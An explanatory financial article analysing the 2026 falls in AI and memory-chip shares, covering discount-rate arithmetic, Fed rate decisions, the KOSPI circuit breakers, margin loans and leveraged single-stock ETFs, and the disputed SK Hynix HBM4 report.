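For a company that pays out all its profit, the simplified price formula, with r as the discount rate and g as the growth rate, becomes:

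price = profit / (r − g)

The table gives the share price per dollar of next year's profit, before and after the discount rate rises from 8% to 8.5%.

| Expected growth | Price at r = 8% | Price at r = 8.5% | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | $16.67 | $15.38 | 8% |
| 5% a year | $33.33 | $28.57 | 14% |
| 6% a year | $50.00 | $40.00 | 20% |

The same half-point rise in r lowers the fast-growing company's share price much more because r − g is smaller to begin with. At 2% growth, the gap widens from 6 points to 6.5, an increase of about 8%. At 6% growth, it widens from 2 points to 2.5, an increase of 25%. AI shares have high expected growth, so they should fall more than shares in a soap maker.

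The formula overstates the danger because it assumes that the discount rate stays higher forever. If r rose to 8.5% for two years and then returned to 8%, the price would fall by about 0.9%, whatever the growth rate. A quarter-point rise that the Fed reversed after a year would lower the price by about 0.2%. In June the median Fed official expected the federal funds rate to be 3.6% at the end of 2027, slightly lower than at the end of 2026. Anyone who believed that forecast had very little reason to sell AI shares because of a rate rise. For the price to fall by 14%, investors would have to believe that the whole path of future rates had moved up, or demand a permanently higher return for risk.

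The formula also fails for a company in the middle of a boom, such as Broadcom, which was forecasting that its AI chip sales would triple in a year. If g is higher than r, the formula gives a meaningless negative price, and if g is only slightly lower than r, the price is enormous. Analysts avoid this problem by forecasting profits year by year until growth slows to a sustainable rate, and using the formula only for the years after that. The table's lesson about distant profits still holds, but its exact percentages do not apply to any real chipmaker.

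Another problem is that the example changes r but not g. Interest rates often rise because the economy is doing well, and then profits may grow faster too. If r and g both rise by half a percentage point, the price does not change.

### The cost of building data centres

Higher rates can also hurt AI companies directly by making data centres more expensive to finance. Hyperscalers were borrowing more to build them, and the Fed's minutes mention AI investment as one reason companies were issuing so many bonds. When borrowing costs rise, some projects are no longer worth building, and chipmakers lose the orders for them.

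Higher interest rates have a fairly small effect on a project that makes a comfortable profit. A company that borrows $10 billion for chips and repays the loan in equal yearly amounts over five years pays $2.31 billion a year at 5% interest and $2.34 billion at 5.5%, an increase of 1.4%. Chips become outdated quickly, so the loan is short and most of each payment goes towards the amount borrowed rather than interest. For a building that the company pays off over 20 years, the same half-point rise increases the yearly payment by 4.3%.

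The half-point increase matters more when margins are thin. If those chips bring in $2.4 billion a year after running costs, it cuts the surplus from $90 million to $58 million, a drop of more than a third. A higher rate therefore mainly threatens AI projects that would barely have been profitable without it, and companies with weak credit, which already pay more to borrow.

There was little sign of this damage in June. According to the minutes, borrowing costs had risen somewhat since April, but the extra yield that companies pay compared with the government had narrowed. Fed officials saw no slowdown in AI spending, and companies kept announcing larger investment plans than expected. The Fed's market manager also expected share sales to help pay for AI infrastructure. A company pays no interest on money it raises by selling shares, but it raises less when its share price falls, so a sharp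 drop in AI shares could make data centres harder to finance even if the Fed left interest rates unchanged.

### Did higher rates really hurt AI shares?

Chip shares rebounded on Monday 8 June although yields were no lower. This is only weak evidence against the idea that fear of higher rates caused Friday's sell-off, since investors may have decided that the selling had gone too far. The period between the Fed's April and June meetings, which includes both the sell-off and the rebound, is a better test. With growth of 5%, a 0.2-point rise in the discount rate should lower prices by about 6%, but the S&P 500 rose by nearly 6% over that period.

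The minutes attribute much of that gain to higher profit expectations, especially for technology companies. This is plausible under the formula. An increase of less than 0.4 percentage points in expected annual growth would be enough to turn a 6% fall into a 6% gain, and nobody can measure long-run growth expectations accurately enough to rule that out. But the formula is a weak test of the explanation, because one can adjust g afterwards to fit any price.

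The rates argument better explains why a strong jobs report might hurt AI shares more than others. When more people have jobs, a restaurant chain gets more customers, so its expected profits rise along with the discount rate. Micron sells memory chips for data centres, and its profits depend far more on the budgets of a few hyperscalers than on how many people found work in May. For Micron, the report raised the discount rate but did very little for expected profit growth. The argument is sensible, but yields rose too little on 5 June for it to explain much of Micron's fall.

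### What the Fed did by early December

The Federal Reserve (2026) left rates unchanged again on 29 July, but this time three members of the committee voted for a rise. According to Babypips (2026), a site for currency traders, a speech by Warsh in late August raised traders' odds of a September rise to between 60% and 67%, and remarks by another Fed official, Christopher Waller, brought them back to about 50% a week later. Less than two weeks after that, the Fed raised its rate by a quarter-point, to between 3.75% and 4%, its first rise since 2023.

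Advisor Perspectives' *Fed's Interest Rate Decision* (2026) reported that the committee voted 10 to 2 in October to leave interest rates unchanged, with both dissenters in favour of another rise. By then, most officials expected the rate to be between 4.1% and 4.4% at the end of the year. The forecasters who had predicted cuts in June had been wrong, at least for 2026.

A weak jobs report came out just before the Fed's next meeting, due on 8 and 9 December. Employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists expected them to add 86,000, though unemployment edged down to 4%. Strong jobs data had made a rate rise more likely in June, but by December traders were so sure of a rise that the weak report hardly changed their expectations. ABC News reported that FedWatch showed a nearly 97% chance of a quarter-point rise and about a 3% chance of a half-point rise. The report mostly made analysts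 doubt that another rise would follow in January.

By 2 December, bond yields had risen much further than they had in June. The ten-year yield was 5.08%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026), more than half a percentage point above its level at the close on 5 June. If the discount rate had risen by the same amount and nothing else had changed, the formula would imply a fall in share prices of about 8% for companies growing at 2% a year and 15% for those growing at 5%. The S&P 500 closed at 7,401.26, almost unchanged from 5 June. The Nasdaq was 4% lower, after a sharp fall in November that had other causes too. Its weaker performance fits the rates argument, since it has more fast-growing companies, but it had lost much less than the formula implies.

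## 8 and 23 June: trading is halted in South Korea

South Korea's main share index, the KOSPI, had far worse days in June than the broad US indexes. It lost 8.3% on Monday 8 June and 10% on Tuesday 23 June, and the Korea Exchange stopped all trading for 20 minutes on both days. The two largest companies in the index are the memory makers Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, so a fall in chip shares was bound to affect it more than the broad US indexes. This explains much of the fall on 8 June, which followed the worst day for US chip shares in six years, but less of the fall on 23 June, when the Nasdaq had lost only 1.3% overnight.

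### Two falls with a record in between

Seoul's market closes at 3:30 p.m., when it is 2:30 a.m. in New York, so Korean investors respond to each US session on their next trading day. On Friday 5 June they were responding to Broadcom's fall, and the KOSPI lost 5.5%. The US jobs report and the 10% drop in the chip index came that night, after Seoul had closed for the weekend. On Monday 8 June the KOSPI opened 1.4% lower, was down 8.4% by 9:03 and closed at 7,484.41, according to *KOSPI plunges 8% on concerns over end of chip earnings cycle* (Jun, 2026). The two-day loss was 13.4%.

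Samsung fell 10.2% and SK Hynix 7.7% on Monday 8 June, according to Financial News' *Trying to Double Their Money, They Ended Up Doubling Their Losses* (2026). Both fell less than Micron had on Friday. Korean shares seem mostly to have been following American ones down, though the weak won probably added to the losses. It had dropped that morning to its lowest against the dollar in 17 years.

The index then gained 22% in ten trading days. It rose 8.2% on 9 June, lost 4.5% on 10 June, closed above 9,000 for the first time on 18 June and set a record of 9,114.55 on Monday 22 June. But between 1 and 19 June, when the KOSPI rose 6.8%, 78% of the shares in it fell, according to Financial News' *If You Exclude Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, It's a Bear Market* (2026).

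On 23 June the KOSPI lost 910.71 points, or 9.99%, and closed at 8,203.84. Samsung fell 12.31% and SK Hynix 12.47%. The index was still almost 10% above its close on 8 June and had nearly doubled since the start of the year.

Bae and Lim (2026), in *KOSPI plunges 9.9% on foreign and institutional selling*, first call the fall the biggest on record, then specify that it was the biggest in points but only the fifth biggest by percentage. The percentage matters to an investor, while the number of points depends on the level of the index. A 10% fall is 900 points when the index is at 9,000 and 500 points when it is at 5,000. Kim (2026) gives the four larger percentage falls in *KOSPI slump exceeds the shock from the '9·11 attacks'*.

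| Date | Fall in the KOSPI | Background |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2026 | 12.06% | War between the United States and Iran |
| 12 September 2001 | 12.02% | Attacks of 11 September |
| 17 April 2000 | 11.63% | End of the dot-com boom |
| 24 October 2008 | 10.57% | Global financial crisis |
| 23 June 2026 | 9.99% | Sell-off in chip shares |

Three of the other four came with a war, a terrorist attack or a banking crisis. Nothing of that kind happened on 22 or 23 June. The nearest match is April 2000, when investors were also selling technology shares that had risen very fast.

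### How the Korea Exchange pauses trading

The exchange's milder safeguard, the sidecar, pauses program trading, in which computers send orders for baskets of shares at once. Many of these programs trade on gaps between share prices and futures on the KOSPI 200, an index of 200 large companies. If the futures drop below the value of the shares, a program buys the futures and sells the shares, which spreads the drop to the stock market. The exchange introduced the sidecar in 1996 to interrupt that process (Lee, 2026, *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*).

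A sidecar begins when the most heavily traded KOSPI 200 futures contract has stayed at least 5% above or below its previous close for one minute. The exchange then suspends program orders in the direction of the move for five minutes. It can do this once a day, but not in the first five minutes of trading or the last 40, according to DigitalToday (2026). Futures trading continues, and individual investors can still trade. The exchange can also use a sidecar to slow a rise, as it did on 9 June, when the KOSPI was recovering.

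A circuit breaker halts trading for all investors. The table is based on Korea Exchange's *Circuit Breakers in stock market*. In each case, the fall must last for one minute.

| Stage | Fall from the previous close | Further condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 8% | None | Trading stops for 20 minutes |
| 2 | More than 15% | At least 1% below the level that set off stage 1 | Trading stops for another 20 minutes |
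| 3 | More than 20% | At least 1% below the level that set off stage 2 | The market closes for the day |

During a 20-minute halt, investors can cancel orders but not place new ones. The exchange then collects orders for ten minutes and sets a single price for each share before normal trading resumes. It can use each stage once a day, and it cannot begin stage 1 or 2 after 2:50 p.m., 40 minutes before the close.

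On 23 June the KOSPI opened 0.3% lower, rose briefly to 9,175 and began to slide at about 9:20. By 10:30 it was down 2.1%. At 11:37 the exchange triggered a sidecar on the Kosdaq, Seoul's market for smaller companies, and at 11:40:44 it triggered one on the KOSPI. At 2:20 p.m. the KOSPI was down 7.4%. The exchange triggered the stage 1 circuit breaker at 2:33:43, with the index down 8.07% at 8,378.25, according to Korea Economic Daily's *Kospi Suffers 'Black Tuesday,' Plunges 9.99%*.

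The halt began 16 minutes before the cut-off and ended at about 2:54, too late for the exchange to begin stage 2. Stage 3 can only follow stage 2, so under its own rules the exchange could not halt the whole market again that day, however far prices fell, and they fell another 2% by the close.

On 8 June the two safeguards came in the reverse order, because the market fell so fast that the circuit breaker took effect at 9:03, before the exchange could use a sidecar. The halt and the reopening auction lasted until about 9:33, and a sidecar followed at 9:34. The KOSPI then recovered part of its loss until institutions began selling heavily, according to Financial News' *KOSPI Falls Below 7,500 After All* (2026). It closed ten points above the level at which trading had stopped.

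It is hard to tell from these two halts whether halts help, because nobody knows what prices would have done without them. The index fell no further after one and lost another 2% after the other. Critics cited by Lee say that orders build up during a pause and arrive together afterwards, and that investors hurry to sell when they expect a halt. On 23 June the index fell about twice as fast in the last 13 minutes before the halt as it had, on average, over the previous four hours. Investors may have been rushing to sell before the halt, or the sell-off may have been getting worse anyway.

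Sidecars had become routine. The exchange had used them on the KOSPI 43 times in 2026 by 30 July, compared with 26 times in the crisis year of 2008. The United States kept its market-wide circuit breakers but scrapped its own version of the sidecar in 1999, after the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, found that trading halts could get in the way of finding the right price.

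### How much of the loss came from two companies

At the close on 22 June, SK Hynix was worth 2,080 trillion won and Samsung's ordinary shares 2,067 trillion, according to Financial News' *SK hynix Overtakes Samsung Electronics to Become Top KOSPI Company* (2026). All the other companies in the KOSPI had been worth 3,359 trillion won together one trading day earlier. SK Hynix and Samsung therefore each made up a little under 28% of the index. Multiplying each weight by the next day's fall gives:

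SK Hynix: 0.28 × 12.47% ≈ 3.5 percentage points

Samsung: 0.28 × 12.31% ≈ 3.4 percentage points

The two companies together account for about 6.9 points of the 9.99% fall. No pair has nearly as much weight in the S&P 500, where the ten largest companies made up about 41%.

The other 3.1 points came from the remaining 45% of the index, so the rest of the KOSPI fell by about 7% on average. If Samsung and SK Hynix had fallen no further than the others, the index would have lost 7% instead of 10%, which would still have been among the largest one-day falls in its history. The weight of the two companies made the fall larger, but something else must explain why carmakers and builders fell so far. Hyundai Motor, for example, lost 12%. Some of the other companies own large stakes in the chipmakers, such as Samsung Life Insurance, which lost 5.7%.

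### The search for a trigger

Investors had little new information to prompt the selling. *Foreign sell-off in Samsung Electronics, SK hynix drags KOSPI down 10%* (Jun, 2026) quotes Han Ji-young, an analyst at the broker Kiwoom Securities, who pointed out that oil prices, the ten-year US bond yield and the dollar had hardly changed. Han attributed the fall to profit-taking after too much money had gone into chip shares.

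Higher US interest rates are an especially weak explanation for the fall in Seoul. The KOSPI's forward price-earnings ratio was about 8, according to Financial News' *It's Exactly Like the Peak of the Dot-Com Bubble* (2026), against about 21 for the S&P 500. In the simplified price formula, a ratio of 8 means the discount rate exceeds expected growth by 12.5 percentage points. With a discount rate of 8%, investors would expect profits to shrink by 4.5% a year. Raising the discount rate by half a percentage point would then lower the price by only about 4%.

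The low ratio of share prices to forecast profits suggests that investors expected the shortage of memory chips to end and memory makers to lose much of their profit as a result. Investors were paying very little for each won of forecast profit, so if Korean chip shares were in a bubble, it was because the forecasts were too high.

Some investors became nervous on Monday when SK Hynix rose 5.6% and passed Samsung in market value for the first time, counting only ordinary shares. Samsung objected that it was still larger if its preferred shares were included. Hana Securities, a Korean broker, had warned that when a company takes the top spot on expectations alone, without overtaking its rival's profits, it may mark the peak of a bubble, as when Cisco passed Microsoft in 2000. That is only one example, and SK Hynix had the more obvious claim to a higher price because it depends more on memory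 chips than Samsung, which also makes phones and appliances.

Bae and Lim also list among the causes MSCI's decision to leave South Korea off its watchlist for developed-market status. MSCI compiles share indexes that investment funds around the world follow, and it classes South Korea as an emerging market. The government wanted a place on the watchlist, which a country needs before MSCI will promote it, as The Korea Times' *Will Korea finally win MSCI developed market status?* (2026) explains. MSCI left the country off mainly because foreign investors still had trouble trading the won.

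MSCI's announcement came too late to have caused the sell-off. According to Kontan's *MSCI 2026 Market Classification Review* (2026), MSCI published it at 8:39 p.m. Greenwich time on 23 June. That was 5:39 the next morning in Seoul, 14 hours after the market closed. Investors may have sold because they expected bad news, as The Asia Business Daily (2026) suggested, but MSCI had passed South Korea over every year since 2014, so few can have been counting on a different decision. The KOSPI also rose by more than 3% after MSCI announced its decision.

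*KOSPI Plunges Nearly 10% After Regulator Warns on Leveraged ETFs* (Kim, 2026), a Reuters report, connects the selling to remarks by Lee Chan-jin, head of the Financial Supervisory Service, a market regulator. On Monday Lee had said that the government was too hasty in approving funds that double the daily moves of Samsung and SK Hynix, and that it was considering new protections for investors. Holders of chip shares could reasonably worry that curbs on the funds would remove a source of demand. But *FSS chief slams single-stock leverage ETFs* (Hong, 2026) reported the remarks at 3 p.m. on Monday, half an hour before the close. The KOSPI still ended that day at its record and opened only 0.3% lower on Tuesday, so if the remarks set off the sell-off, investors did not react strongly until after Tuesday's open.

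### Foreign sellers and Korean buyers

Foreign investors sold a net 5.79 trillion won ($3.8 billion) of KOSPI shares on 23 June, while Korean individuals bought a net 11.11 trillion won, a daily record. These figures cover the Korea Exchange and Nextrade, a rival trading venue. Reports that give about 4.1 trillion and 8.5 trillion won appear to count only the Korea Exchange. Korean institutions sold slightly more there than foreigners did, so headlines about a foreign sell-off leave out about half of the selling.

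Foreigners had been reducing their holdings for some time. On 22 June they owned 47.5% of Samsung, the lowest share since 2013. Part of the reason may be how professional funds manage risk. When Korean shares rise faster than others, South Korea's weight in the MSCI Emerging Markets Index grows, and foreign investors typically trim their holdings once it passes 24%, according to analysts in Financial News' *Is the semiconductor boom over?* (2026). Managers may do this even if they still like the shares. This plausibly explains steady selling through a rally, but it doesn't explain why so much of the selling came on 23 June.

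Another explanation in the Korean press was that foreign investors were raising cash for SpaceX's share offering. That might explain the 8 June sell-off, but by 23 June SpaceX had been trading for more than a week.

The KOSPI lost roughly 740 trillion won of value on 23 June, nearly 130 times foreigners' net sales. Individuals bought more than ever, but evidently only at much lower prices.

On the Kosdaq, individuals were net sellers while foreigners and institutions were net buyers, and the index still fell 7.9%. This is a good reason not to blame foreigners too much. In both markets, few investors were willing to buy at close to Monday's prices.

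Individual investors bought about 78 trillion won of KOSPI shares in May and June, according to Fortune (2026). Alexander Redman, chief equity strategist at the broker CLSA, told Reuters that swings this large "cannot be explained without heavy retail engagement". He worried about how many of these investors were using borrowed money.

### Borrowed money and forced sales

Margin loans, which brokers make to customers to buy shares, reached 37.8 trillion won on 17 June, up from 27.3 trillion at the end of 2025. Loans against Samsung and SK Hynix shares grew much faster, from 2.5 trillion won to 9.1 trillion, according to Korea Economic Daily's *Retail Investors Pile Into Samsung, SK Hynix With Leverage*.

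Korean brokers generally require the shares in an account to be worth at least 140% of the loan. Suppose an investor buys 10 million won of SK Hynix shares with 4 million won of savings and a loan of 6 million. The shares must stay above 8.4 million won, which allows a fall of 16%. After a 12.47% fall they are worth 8.75 million, and the investor has lost almost a third of the savings. If they fell another 4%, the broker would demand more money, and would sell the shares if the investor couldn't provide it.

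Forced sales can make a fall worse, and they increased in June. On 5 June brokers forced 166.2 billion won of sales, the most since October 2023 and at least five times the amount on any of the previous four days, according to The Korea Times' *KOSPI rout pushes forced stock sales to highest level* (2026). But the total was slightly higher on 9 June, at 169.8 billion won, even though the KOSPI rose 8.2% that day. Customers get some time to pay, so many forced sales come after the fall that caused them. Those made on 23 June would mostly have reflected price moves in the days before, when the index was near its record.

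The sums were also small. The 169.8 billion won of forced sales on 9 June was about 3% of what foreigners sold on 23 June, and the 9.1 trillion won of loans against Samsung and SK Hynix was less than 0.25% of the two companies' value. These totals leave out people who borrowed from a bank to buy shares, and people who sold early because they feared a demand from their broker. Even so, forced sales look like a minor cause of both falls.

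According to Korea Economic Daily's *Korea Margin Debt Hits Record as Samsung, SK Hynix Spur Retail Leverage*, South Korea's central bank, the Bank of Korea, also judged in a report of 4 June that total margin loans were not excessive compared with the value of the market. It was more concerned about their growth. They had risen 72.5% during 2025, twice as fast as in the United States or China, and the bank warned that forced sales could deepen a fall if foreign investors and institutions were reducing their risk at the same time.

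### Funds that double the daily move

The funds that Lee Chan-jin criticised began trading on 27 May. Fourteen were designed to return twice the daily move of Samsung or SK Hynix shares, and two more were designed to gain when the shares fell. The Financial Services Commission, which sets the rules for South Korea's markets, had allowed the funds because Koreans were already buying similar ones in Hong Kong, where investors had less protection. The Financial Supervisory Service had warned about the funds on 11 May.

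Individuals accounted for 92% of the trading. One woman in Seoul told Kim and Park, in *Chip rout puts Korea's 'ant' investors to the test*, that the funds appealed because SK Hynix had become too expensive to buy outright and "everyone is talking about the leveraged ETFs". (An ETF is a fund whose units trade like shares.) Her second reason is close to Shiller's description of how enthusiasm spreads in a bubble. The price of a unit probably mattered too, since a single SK Hynix share cost 2.9 million won (about $1,900) on 22 June and the funds sold for far less.

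Like the US fund that doubles Micron's moves, these funds have to sell after a fall, by an amount equal to twice the percentage fall multiplied by their assets. The 16 funds held more than $9 billion by 23 June, up from $3 billion at launch, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Warning Lights Flash for Leveraged ETFs as Korean AI Stocks Plunge*. If nearly all of that was in the funds that double a stock's moves, a fall of 12.4% required them to sell about $2.2 billion, or 3.4 trillion won. Korean institutions sold a net 5.5 trillion won across both venues that day, and some of those sales probably came from the funds or the banks that supply their exposure.

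This sum is much larger than the forced sales, and the selling had to be in just two shares, but it probably overstates the pressure. Financial News' *Still the Only One We Can Trust* (2026) reported that individuals bought the funds heavily as prices fell, putting a net 638.6 billion won into the most popular one. Such a fund has to add exposure worth twice the new money it receives, so that purchase alone could have offset more than a third of the selling. As with the US funds on 5 June, most of the fall also came too early to be explained by the funds' end-of-day sales, since the KOSPI had already lost 7.4% by 2:20 p.m. Those sales may well have contributed to the last 2% after the halt.

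On 4 March, before the funds existed, the KOSPI lost 12% while Japan's and Taiwan's markets lost 3% to 4%. This is better evidence that the funds were not the main reason for Seoul's violent moves. The index already depended on two companies, and many individuals were already trading with borrowed money. AMRO (2026), an organisation that monitors East Asian economies, finds the evidence on leveraged funds in general mixed, but thinks that a fund tied to one share can add to that share's swings, and to the whole market's if the company is large enough.

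The swings continued. On 26 June the exchange triggered another circuit breaker, when Apple's plan to raise prices because of the memory shortage made investors fear weaker demand for chips, according to Financial News' *I Feel Like I'm Going to Get Motion Sickness* (2026). On 16 July, during a month of further falls, the authorities suspended new listings of single-share leveraged funds and banned advertising for the existing ones. They also decided to raise the deposit individuals need before buying from 10 million won to 30 million, all in cash, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Financial Authorities Prepare and Announce Measures on Single-Stock Leveraged Products* (2026). These measures were likely to reduce the number of buyers, but the funds would still have to sell near the close every day that prices fell. AMRO suggested letting the funds spread those trades over a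 longer period.

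## 23 June: the fall in chip shares outside South Korea

A few hours after the KOSPI fell 10% on Tuesday 23 June, the chip index fell 7.9% in New York. Memory makers were among the worst performers almost everywhere. This time, no surprising jobs report or company forecast had triggered the fall. Some investors took it as the first sign of weaker demand for AI chips, while others thought too many people had bought the same shares and were now selling them.

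### How the fall spread

On Monday 22 June the Nasdaq lost 1.3%, even though the chip index set a record that day. Alphabet fell 5.1%, losing about $225 billion in market value, after two leading AI researchers left Google for Anthropic and OpenAI (Kim, *Alphabet shares tumble 5% as Google loses two key AI researchers*, 2026). One of them, John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind (Kahn, *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, 2026). Amazon fell nearly 5%, and SpaceX fell 16%, ten days after its shares began trading. None of this gave investors much reason to sell Micron, since researchers who move from Google to Anthropic still need chips.

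Tuesday's selling of chip shares seems to have started in Asia, most likely in Seoul, and spread to Europe and New York. Sharecast News' *Asia report* (2026) presents the losses in Asia as a response to the falls on Wall Street, but Asian markets rose at first on Tuesday, even though investors there already knew about Alphabet. Taiwan's main index, the Taiex, reached a record during the day, and the KOSPI also rose briefly before it began to slide.

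| Index | Fall on 23 June | Falls in some chip and AI shares |
|---|---|---|
| Nikkei 225 (Japan) | 3.6% | Kioxia 15.1%, SoftBank 10.1%, Tokyo Electron 6.2% |
| Taiex (Taiwan) | 1.3% | Nanya 10%, Macronix 7.3%, TSMC 0.8% |
| Hang Seng (Hong Kong) | 1.8% | |
| STOXX 600 (Europe) | 0.7% | Infineon 5.8%, ASML 5.5% |
| Nasdaq (United States) | 2.2% | SanDisk 13.6%, Micron 13.2%, Nvidia 4.1% |
| Dow (United States) | 0.1% | |

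The Japanese share prices come from JM Financial Services (2026). Kioxia makes memory chips, Tokyo Electron makes equipment for chip factories, and SoftBank is a holding company with a large investment in OpenAI. The biggest losers Sharecast News lists in Hong Kong were a mining company, a solar manufacturer and a gold retailer, so chip shares probably explain little of that market's fall.

Taiwan's market fell only slightly. TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's processors and makes up more than 40% of the market's value, hardly fell, while the memory maker Nanya fell by the 10% daily limit, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares end down as memory chip suppliers face sell-off* (2026). Timing partly explains the small loss. Taiwan's market closes at 2:30 p.m. Seoul time, about four minutes before the Korea Exchange halted trading, so Taiwanese investors could not respond to the halt until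 Wednesday. During trading that day, the Taiex was down another 2.5% and the Nikkei was down 1.1%, according to AP's *Asian stocks are mixed after big tech sell off*.

In Europe, ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print circuits onto chips, lost 5.5%. Joaquim (2026), in *European Stocks Pull Back from Records*, blamed fears that hyperscalers had overspent and would have to cut back. Shares in Siemens and other industrial companies that supply data centres fell too.

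In New York the Nasdaq closed at 25,587.04 and the S&P 500 fell 1.44% to 7,365.46, according to Financial News' *Major indexes fall together as Micron plunges 13%* (2026). Both indexes ended slightly below their 5 June closes, even though the chip index was still up about 5% for the month. The Dow, which contains few chipmakers, lost only 47 points. Nvidia's fall took its market value below $5 trillion, but Microsoft gained 1.8% and Amazon 0.6%. Software companies such as Salesforce also rose, according to Chauhan's *Chip stocks plunge, but bargain-hunters limit scale of tech rout*.

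Interest rates do not explain the fall very well. Investors had come to expect a rate rise by September, and two-year yields had recently reached a 16-month high. But Cooper and Oguh reported in *Tech selloff drags global stocks lower* that two-year and ten-year yields both fell slightly on Tuesday.

### The report about SK Hynix

The most specific reason to doubt demand came from a 23 June report in Chosun Biz, a South Korean business news outlet, that SK Hynix was slowing its move to HBM4. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked layers of DRAM, a computer's working memory. It sits next to an AI processor and supplies it with data much faster than ordinary DRAM can. HBM4 is the generation used in Rubin, Nvidia's next AI processor. Awesome Capital's *Korean Article That Sent Memory Stocks Tumbling And Sparked A Global Selloff* (2026), a blog post that reproduces the article in English,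 calls the report the catalyst for the fall.

Joaquim (2026), in *Chip Stocks Hold Selloff*, took the slowdown as "a sign that demand for compute could slow", where "compute" means the processing power that AI uses. *The Memory Misread*, by the blogger markinstitute, explains the reasoning behind this view before arguing against it. The reasoning is that AI processors are the only important use for HBM, so HBM orders should reflect how many processors customers want. SK Hynix sells more HBM than any other company, so it should be among the first to notice if orders weaken. If it isn't rushing to make more, it may have seen signs of weaker orders.

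But the article mostly attributes SK Hynix's plans to the scarcity of ordinary DRAM, which had raised its operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, more than 15 percentage points above HBM's. The company therefore planned to keep some production lines on the older HBM3E and put more effort into ordinary DRAM. Customers were paying extraordinary prices for that DRAM, so SK Hynix was not short of demand.

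The article's only evidence of weaker AI demand was a remark by an unnamed person familiar with SK Hynix, who said production forecasts for Nvidia's Rubin processors were "trending downward". The person gave no figures or explanation. The forecasts might have fallen because Nvidia's customers wanted fewer processors or because Nvidia was running late. Markinstitute considered a delay more likely. Awesome Capital suspected trouble with the processors' equipment racks, which had become very expensive, largely because of memory prices.

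Estimates from the market research firm TrendForce suggest that SK Hynix was losing orders to Samsung. TrendForce's *Memory Giants Split on HBM4 Strategy* (2026) lowered its estimate of SK Hynix's HBM4 shipments for the year from 4.5 billion gigabits to 4 billion and raised Samsung's from 3.5 billion to 4 billion, leaving their combined total at 8 billion. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) attributes SK Hynix's cut to its shift towards ordinary memory and to delays in qualification, the testing that customers do before buying a chip in volume. TrendForce also lowered its estimate for Micron slightly, so total supply may have shrunk a little, but not enough to justify a 13% fall in Micron's shares.

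Some of the news in the June article was also old. The South Korean outlet ZDNet had reported in April that SK Hynix would cut its HBM4 volumes for 2026 by 20% to 30%, according to TrendForce's *HBM4 Strategies Diverge* (2026). Chip shares then rose for two months. If the content of the June article moved prices, investors must have overlooked the April report or put great weight on one anonymous remark about Rubin.

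The article could have hurt memory makers in another way. If SK Hynix makes more ordinary DRAM, DRAM prices may fall, which would be bad for Micron and Nanya even if Nvidia sells as many processors as ever. This explanation fits Tuesday's losses better than a general fear about AI, because TSMC and Nvidia fell much less than the memory makers. But it doesn't explain why SanDisk fell furthest of the large US memory makers. SanDisk makes flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, and extra DRAM would have little effect on flash prices.

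### Fears about memory prices and cheaper AI

Investors had reason to worry about memory prices before the article came out. DRAM cost about 7.6 times as much in June as a year earlier, according to Bernstein Research figures in Axios' *Why the memory chip boom is a problem* (2026). Memory prices have risen and collapsed many times, because manufacturers respond to shortages by building factories, which tend to open at around the same time. Most analysts expected supply to stay tight until around mid-2027. SemiMedia's *Memory chip prices may peak sooner as AI-driven rally faces demand risks* (2026) reported on 8 June that Kal Ackerman of the brokerage Raymond James had warned prices could peak sooner.

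Investors had a similar scare in early June over SOCAMM, a type of memory module in Nvidia's Rubin servers. Nvidia had reduced the amount of this memory, and some investors took that as a sign of weakening demand. Park (2026), in *SOCAMM’s Contraction Doesn’t Signal Slowing Demand*, reported that South Korean brokers disagreed and blamed the memory shortage. Customers will order servers with less memory both when they can't get enough and when they want less, so a reduction alone doesn't show which is the cause. Memory prices can help distinguish the two, since they should rise in a shortage and fall when demand is weak, and in June they were still rising.

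Jeffrey Favuzza, a trading-desk analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, wrote that clients had been asking for two or three weeks about Chinese open models, which anyone can download, and about companies trying to use fewer tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. If customers can do the same work with less computing, they may need fewer chips, but lower costs may also lead them to use much more AI. Favuzza gave no figures on which effect was larger. Favuzza and his team did not think Tuesday's fall had a single cause, according to Nguyen's *Micron and Sandisk lead a sharp tech selloff in a 'gut-check' moment*.

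### The argument that the selling was technical

Traders call a fall technical when it has more to do with who owns the shares and how they trade them than with news about profits. Sethi, who writes a market newsletter, quotes Jack Janasiewicz, a portfolio manager at Natixis, describing Tuesday's selling as "more of a technical related selloff than anything else". His evidence was that many shares had held up from the opening of trading, so the selling was narrow. DePorre (2026) agrees in *The Rotation Out of AI Plays Out*, reporting that about 51% of US shares rose that day.

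Narrow selling is weak evidence that the fall was technical. Investors worried only about demand for AI chips would also have sold chip shares and kept their shares in banks and hospitals. Narrow selling counts against a fear of recession, or of higher interest rates across the economy, but it cannot distinguish a technical fall from one caused by worries about demand.

The size of the earlier gains is better evidence. After losing more than 13% on Tuesday, SanDisk was still up 727% for the year and Micron 269%, according to *Tech stocks tumble in Asia, US* (Chivers, 2026). Amanda Agati, chief investment officer at PNC Asset Management, told Cooper and Oguh that by technical measures the chip index had been more overbought than at any time in three years. Investors sold the shares that had made them the most money, which would also explain why SanDisk fell so far despite having nothing to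 do with HBM. As on 5 June, though, the pattern could simply mean that volatile shares rise and fall more than others.

*韩国引爆“黑色星期二”，全球芯片股大牛市遭“当头棒喝”，只是“技术性调整”吗？*, an article by 龙 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports Goldman Sachs data that give a more mixed picture. Peter Callahan, a technology specialist at the bank, called the selling orderly. Trading volume on the Nasdaq was close to its average for the previous 20 days, and clients mostly asked what Callahan was seeing and showed no sign of having changed their minds about AI. But short sales, in which investors sell borrowed shares and gain if the price falls, made up 60% of hedge funds' selling, compared with a recent average of about 50%. Some of these funds may only have been protecting themselves against losses on chip shares they still owned, but the selling was more than profit-taking.

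Two other conditions may have made the fall worse. About 65% of US companies were in the quiet period before their quarterly results, when they generally don't buy back their own shares, so a regular source of demand was missing. Leveraged funds that track technology and chip shares had also grown to almost $190 billion, according to Funds Society. If all of these funds doubled daily moves and the shares they track fell 2.2%, as the Nasdaq did, they would have had to sell about $8 billion of shares near the close. The real amount was probably larger, because chip shares fell further and some funds triple daily moves.

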